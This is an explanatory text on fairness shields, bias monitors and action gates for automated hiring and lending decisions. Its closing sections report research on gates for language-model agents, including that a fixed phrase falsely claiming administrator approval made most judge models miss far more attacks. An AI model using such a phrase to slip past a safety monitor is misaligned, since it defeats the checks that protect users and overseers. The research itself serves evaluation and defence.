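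Experts may well notice when advice doesn't fit the file. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This suggests that staff can catch some errors, but a shield's corrections would look much like errors to someone who judges one file at a time.

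Experts may also depart from advice more often for one group. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode a recommendation for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Decisions can therefore be unbalanced even when the advice is balanced. A shield could record the expert's decisions instead of its own advice and adjust later advice to compensate, but it couldn't guarantee balanced decisions.

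The opposite problem is that people follow advice they should reject. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. If recruiters defer to a shield in the same way, the gap will stay small, but the shield will in effect be making the decisions.

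In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score, even when a person signs the final decision.

The company also has to decide whether to tell the expert which recommendations the shield has changed. If it does, the expert can easily change them back. If it doesn't, the expert is responsible for the decision without knowing that an applicant's group affected the advice, which is hard to reconcile with effective oversight. The company could be more open by showing the expert the classifier's original recommendation and the current gap between the groups. The shield's guarantee would then no longer cover even the recommendations, but the expert would know what they were being asked to weigh.

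## What happens when the shield's information is wrong

A recruiter can question a figure that looks wrong, but a shield uses whatever figures it receives. Its fairness guarantee depends on some of them being right, while errors in the others only affect cost. For a fixed-horizon shield, the inputs divide as follows:

| Input | Effect of an error |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of future recommendations | Higher cost, but the run stays fair |
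| Intervention costs | Different applicants bear the reversals, but the run stays fair |
| An applicant's group | The true gap can exceed the threshold |
| An applicant's true label (equal opportunity only) | The true gap can exceed the threshold |
| Number of decisions in the run | The gap can exceed the threshold when the run ends |

In Cano Córdoba's example with 50 decisions and a threshold of 0.2, the gap was 0.208 after 48 candidates. The shield could still correct this in the remaining two decisions, but if the company stopped hiring at that point, the run would end unfair.

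### Wrong forecasts

Suppose the designer of the two-applicant shield mixes up the classifier's acceptance rates, entering 0.2 for speakers of A and 0.9 for speakers of B instead of the reverse. The shield then accepts every first applicant who speaks A, including those the classifier rejected. Its expected cost rises from 0.177 to 0.247, but both applicants in a mixed pair still get the same decision.

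In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) nevertheless list the need to know these probabilities precisely as a limitation of fairness shields. A fixed-horizon shield needs this knowledge to achieve the lowest cost, but not to ensure fairness.

The exception is an input that the designer has given a probability of zero. In the bank data, the smaller age group makes up 2.6% of people, so a random sample of 100 past customers would include none of them about 7% of the time. A designer who relied on such a sample might give the group a probability of zero. The shield's calculations would then include only one group, so it would find no possible gap and confirm every recommendation. If the first 99 applicants came from the larger group and the bank accepted about half of them, a final applicant from the smaller group would produce a gap of about 0.5 whatever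 the shield decided. Giving every group a small positive probability prevents this. For equal opportunity, the designer must also allow for both possible labels.

Retraining the classifier in the middle of a run can make previously accurate forecasts wrong. The company can then estimate the new probabilities and recompute the shield from the current counts. Doing so preserves the guarantee, because whether the run can still end fairly depends on the counts and on which groups might still apply, not on how likely each recommendation is.

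### Wrong groups

Suppose 50 speakers of each language apply, but the company records five from each group under the wrong language.

| Recorded language | True language | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 45 | 30 |
| A | B | 5 | 0 |
| B | B | 45 | 20 |
| B | A | 5 | 5 |

The recorded acceptance rates are 30/50 and 25/50, so the shield has kept the gap at its threshold of 0.1. The true rates are 35/50 and 20/50, a gap of 0.3.

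This is the worst case for that recorded gap, because every misfiled speaker of A was accepted and every misfiled speaker of B was rejected. Random errors do less harm. If accepted and rejected members of each group are equally likely to be misfiled, each recorded rate is 90% of one group's true rate plus 10% of the other's. The recorded gap is then 0.8 times the true gap, so a recorded gap of 0.1 means a true gap of 0.125.

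A stricter threshold can compensate for a few errors. With 50 people in each group, misfiling one person from each group into the other makes the true gap differ from the gap the shield measures by at most 0.04. A company that expects no more than one such pair could set the shield's threshold at 0.06 to keep the true gap within 0.1.

Group cut-offs have the same weakness because they also need each applicant's group. A model that is trained to be fair and doesn't use the applicant's group after deployment is not affected by later errors in recording it, although errors in the training data can still affect the model's decisions.

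### Labels that never arrive

An equal opportunity shield needs true labels, but a bank has to lend to applicants to learn whether they repay. Cano and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Fairness* that research on lending usually assumes the bank also learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The missing labels can hide any gap. Suppose 50 members of each group would repay, and the bank lends to 40 of them in group A and 10 in group B. The true acceptance rates among qualified people are 0.8 and 0.2. But the bank observes only the qualified people it accepted, so both recorded rates are 1 and the recorded gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.1, a shield using this record could confirm every rejection once nine people from each group had repaid, because no rejection would lower a recorded rate.

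The bank could lend to a random tenth of the people it would otherwise reject and count each one who repays as ten. In this example, it would expect to find one qualified person from A and four from B. But it would find no qualified person from A about 35% of the time, so its estimate of the gap would be rough. The shield could no longer guarantee equal opportunity on every run, and the bank would have to accept some extra defaults.

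### When decisions change the population

Lending decisions can also affect who is creditworthy later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a single round of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it. It shows that requiring demographic parity or equal opportunity can reduce a disadvantaged group's average score in cases where lending purely for profit would not. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of analysis to many rounds of simulated lending.

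*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) used the simulation software from that work. A repaid loan added one point to the borrower's score, and a default took one away. In the long run, a bank that maximised its own reward produced a smaller gap in average scores than one that also enforced equal opportunity.

A shield can do similar harm if it raises a group's acceptance rate by approving risky loans. If a borrower has a 40% chance of repaying, the expected change in their score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so ten such loans would lower the group's total score by two points on average. If a default took away two points instead of one, any loan with less than a two-thirds chance of repayment would lower the expected score.

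The fixed-horizon guarantee for demographic parity still holds after these changes because it covers every possible sequence of applicants, whereas group cut-offs chosen for last year's population may no longer equalise acceptance rates this year. The shield guarantees only that the bank accepts both groups at similar rates, which may not be good for the people who get the loans.

### Energy shields with unknown or drifting rates

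An energy shield depends more on the classifier's acceptance rate, because it uses that rate to set how strongly it intervenes. If the rate is fixed but unknown, *Energy Shields for Fairness* proposes estimating it from the classifier's recommendations so far and adjusting the energy function after each one. The share of acceptances still converges to the target with probability 1. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65, it converged slightly more slowly than when the shield was given the rate.

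Even an estimate that stays wrong may do limited damage. In the earlier example with a target of 0.5 and a pivot of 0.4, a shield that used the same family of energy functions but always used a rate of 0.60 instead of 0.65 would let the share settle at about 0.51.

If the rate keeps changing in an unknown way, the paper no longer guarantees that the share converges to a target, only that it eventually stays between two limits, L and R. These are the shares reached under the two most extreme classifiers. If a classifier rejects everyone, acceptances come only from the shield's reversals, so the share settles at the point L below the pivot where ζ(L) = L. If it accepts everyone, the share settles at the point R above the pivot where ζ(R) = 1 − R. Any other pattern of recommendations keeps the long-run share between these two points.

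For the energy function in the earlier example, these limits are about 0.29 and 0.55. A steeper function narrows the range but makes the shield intervene more often. One function from the paper's simulations, with a pivot of 0.5, gives limits of about 0.43 and 0.57.

Both theorems cover a single stream of decisions. The paper proves convergence for the difference between two groups' acceptance rates only when those rates are fixed and known.

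### Monitors that estimate bias without intervening

A monitor observes decisions and estimates how biased the process is, without changing them. It reports the bias as a range, called a confidence interval, which narrows as evidence accumulates.

Suppose 1,000 people from each language group have applied, and the classifier has recommended accepting 600 speakers of A and 450 speakers of B. If its acceptance probabilities are fixed, a standard formula puts each of them within ε of the observed rate with probability at least 1 − δ, where

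ε = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

and n is the number of applicants from that group. To be 95% confident about both groups together, the monitor allows each an error probability of 0.025. This gives ε = √(ln 80 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.047. The observed gap is 0.15, so the gap in acceptance probabilities lies between about 0.056 and 0.244. The classifier is very probably biased, but its gap may still be below 0.1.

This interval is valid for a check at one moment chosen in advance. A company that checks after every decision has many more chances to be misled by a run of unusual cases. Henzinger and colleagues therefore distinguish monitors that are reliable at each moment from those reliable at all moments together. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives a formula for continuous checking, which widens the interval to between −0.046 and 0.346. Since this interval includes zero, the company couldn't yet rule out that the classifier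 was unbiased.

The monitor in the 2023 lending study estimates a group's average score, which changes as people repay or default. It subtracts the known changes from the observed scores, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and then adds the changes back to estimate the current one. Suppose the first borrower in a group of 100 has a score of 6 and repays, which raises the group's average by 0.01. The next applicant has a score of 4, or 3.99 after subtracting that change. The estimated starting average is (6 + 3.99) ÷ 2 = 4.995, and the current estimate is 5.005. After many more observations, Henzinger and colleagues can put a confidence interval around this estimate. Each update took about three microseconds.

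The method works only if the monitor has the correct rule for how each outcome changes the average. With a wrong rule, it can report a narrow range that excludes the true value. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a process that very rarely switches between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. In the long run, half of all tosses are heads. But if the first 1,000 tosses all use the first coin and 900 land heads, a monitor designed for a single fixed coin will put the long-run share of heads between 86% and 94%.

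Cano and colleagues propose combining monitors with shields so that shields can work on systems whose behaviour nobody knows in advance. The monitor would estimate the acceptance rates for the shield to use. The energy shield that estimates its classifier's acceptance rate is a simple version of this.

A monitor can also help the company decide when to retrain the classifier. It should examine the classifier's recommendations, because the shield keeps the final decisions balanced even as the classifier gets worse. A growing gap in the recommendations would indicate a problem.

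### False reports and tampering

Some errors may be deliberate. If a vendor reported an intervention cost of 1 instead of 0.2 for speakers of A in the two-applicant example, a recommended speaker of A who applied first would always be accepted instead of always rejected. A company can prevent this by setting the costs itself.

False group entries can hide a large gap. In the table of misfiled applicants, ten false entries made a gap of 0.3 look like 0.1. An operator could also invent rejected applicants to lower a group's recorded acceptance rate, or omit real ones to raise it. The company should record each person's group before the classifier makes its recommendation, and an auditor should compare a sample of entries with an independent source.

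The shield itself also needs checking, because a proof about a method doesn't guarantee that a programmer implemented it correctly. For demographic parity over 100 decisions with constant costs, there are about 4.6 million combinations of counts. A regulator's computer could follow every combination the shield can reach and check that no final one breaks the threshold. This check would not detect unnecessary interventions, so a shield built from the misprinted decision formula would pass.

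After the check, the company must make sure that it deploys the same program and that nobody can secretly reset the counters. Resetting them after an unbalanced month would start a new record, and records that are each fair on their own can be unfair when combined.

### What a gate can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced without interfering in compliant runs, even with reliable inputs and a correct program. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studied gates for software agents that use language models to send email, move money and edit files. A gate allows, blocks or replaces each action before it happens, because many actions can't be undone. Ray requires the gate to prevent every violation and leave every compliant sequence of actions unchanged.

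Ray proved that a gate with exact information can do both only for safety properties, those in which every violation occurs at a definite point. It must also be possible to determine from the record so far whether the next action would cause a violation. For example, the gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers, but not a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but the gate has to accept or reject it immediately.

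This limit also applies to classifiers. The rule that a company must eventually accept somebody, with no deadline, is not a safety property. A gate that never changes a compliant run would have to confirm every rejection, even if the classifier rejected everyone forever.

Ray's positive result, that a gate can enforce a safety property without changing compliant runs, applies less well here. In Ray's model, blocking an action leaves the record unchanged and is always safe. Rejecting a loan that the applicant can't afford is similar. But in a fairness record, a rejection counts as much as an acceptance, and the shield can't choose who applies next. Demographic parity at a fixed horizon is a safety property, yet the shield may have to intervene even when the run could still end fairly without intervention, as in the earlier example where the first 19 applicants all spoke A.

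### When the gate relies on a fallible judge

Some rules depend on facts that a program can't check exactly, such as whether a payslip is forged. Suppose a detector gives each payslip one of three scores:

| Score | Share of forged payslips | Share of genuine payslips |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 70% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 10% |

If the lender blocks only payslips with high scores, it misses 20% of forgeries and blocks 10% of genuine payslips. If it also blocks those with medium scores, it misses 5% of forgeries and blocks 30% of genuine payslips. It can miss exactly 10% of forgeries by blocking all payslips with high scores and a random two thirds of those with medium scores, which blocks about 23% of genuine payslips.

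Ray used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, to show that no rule, combination of rules or wrapper can improve on this trade-off using only the same information. Improving on it requires better information, for example from a model that examines the payslip more closely.

Ray's theorem applies directly to a classifier's safety shield when a fallible model has to judge whether a case breaks the rule. A fairness shield has the same problem if a model has to guess people's groups or whether rejected applicants were qualified, but not if it only counts correctly recorded groups and decisions. The theorem concerns single yes-or-no judgements and doesn't give the size of the resulting gap between groups.

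Ray tested 23 judge models on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attacks. When Ray set thresholds to guarantee that judges would miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge had to block everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges' quality, because each threshold was based on 17 or 18 attacks and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% limit without blocking everything.

The judges were also easy to mislead. Ray added a short, fixed phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action. For eight of the 11 judges tested this way, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

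The trade-off for a single decision also doesn't predict what happens after a block. In 949 trials with a software agent, one gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 paired trials, the gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate because blocking an action had changed what the agent did next.

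A rejected loan applicant may give up or return with different figures. Ray proved that two systems can behave identically without a gate, and have equally accurate judges, yet need different amounts of intervention because they respond differently to being blocked. A lender therefore can't learn the full effect of a safety shield from past applications alone, and also needs evidence of how applicants respond once the shield is in use.
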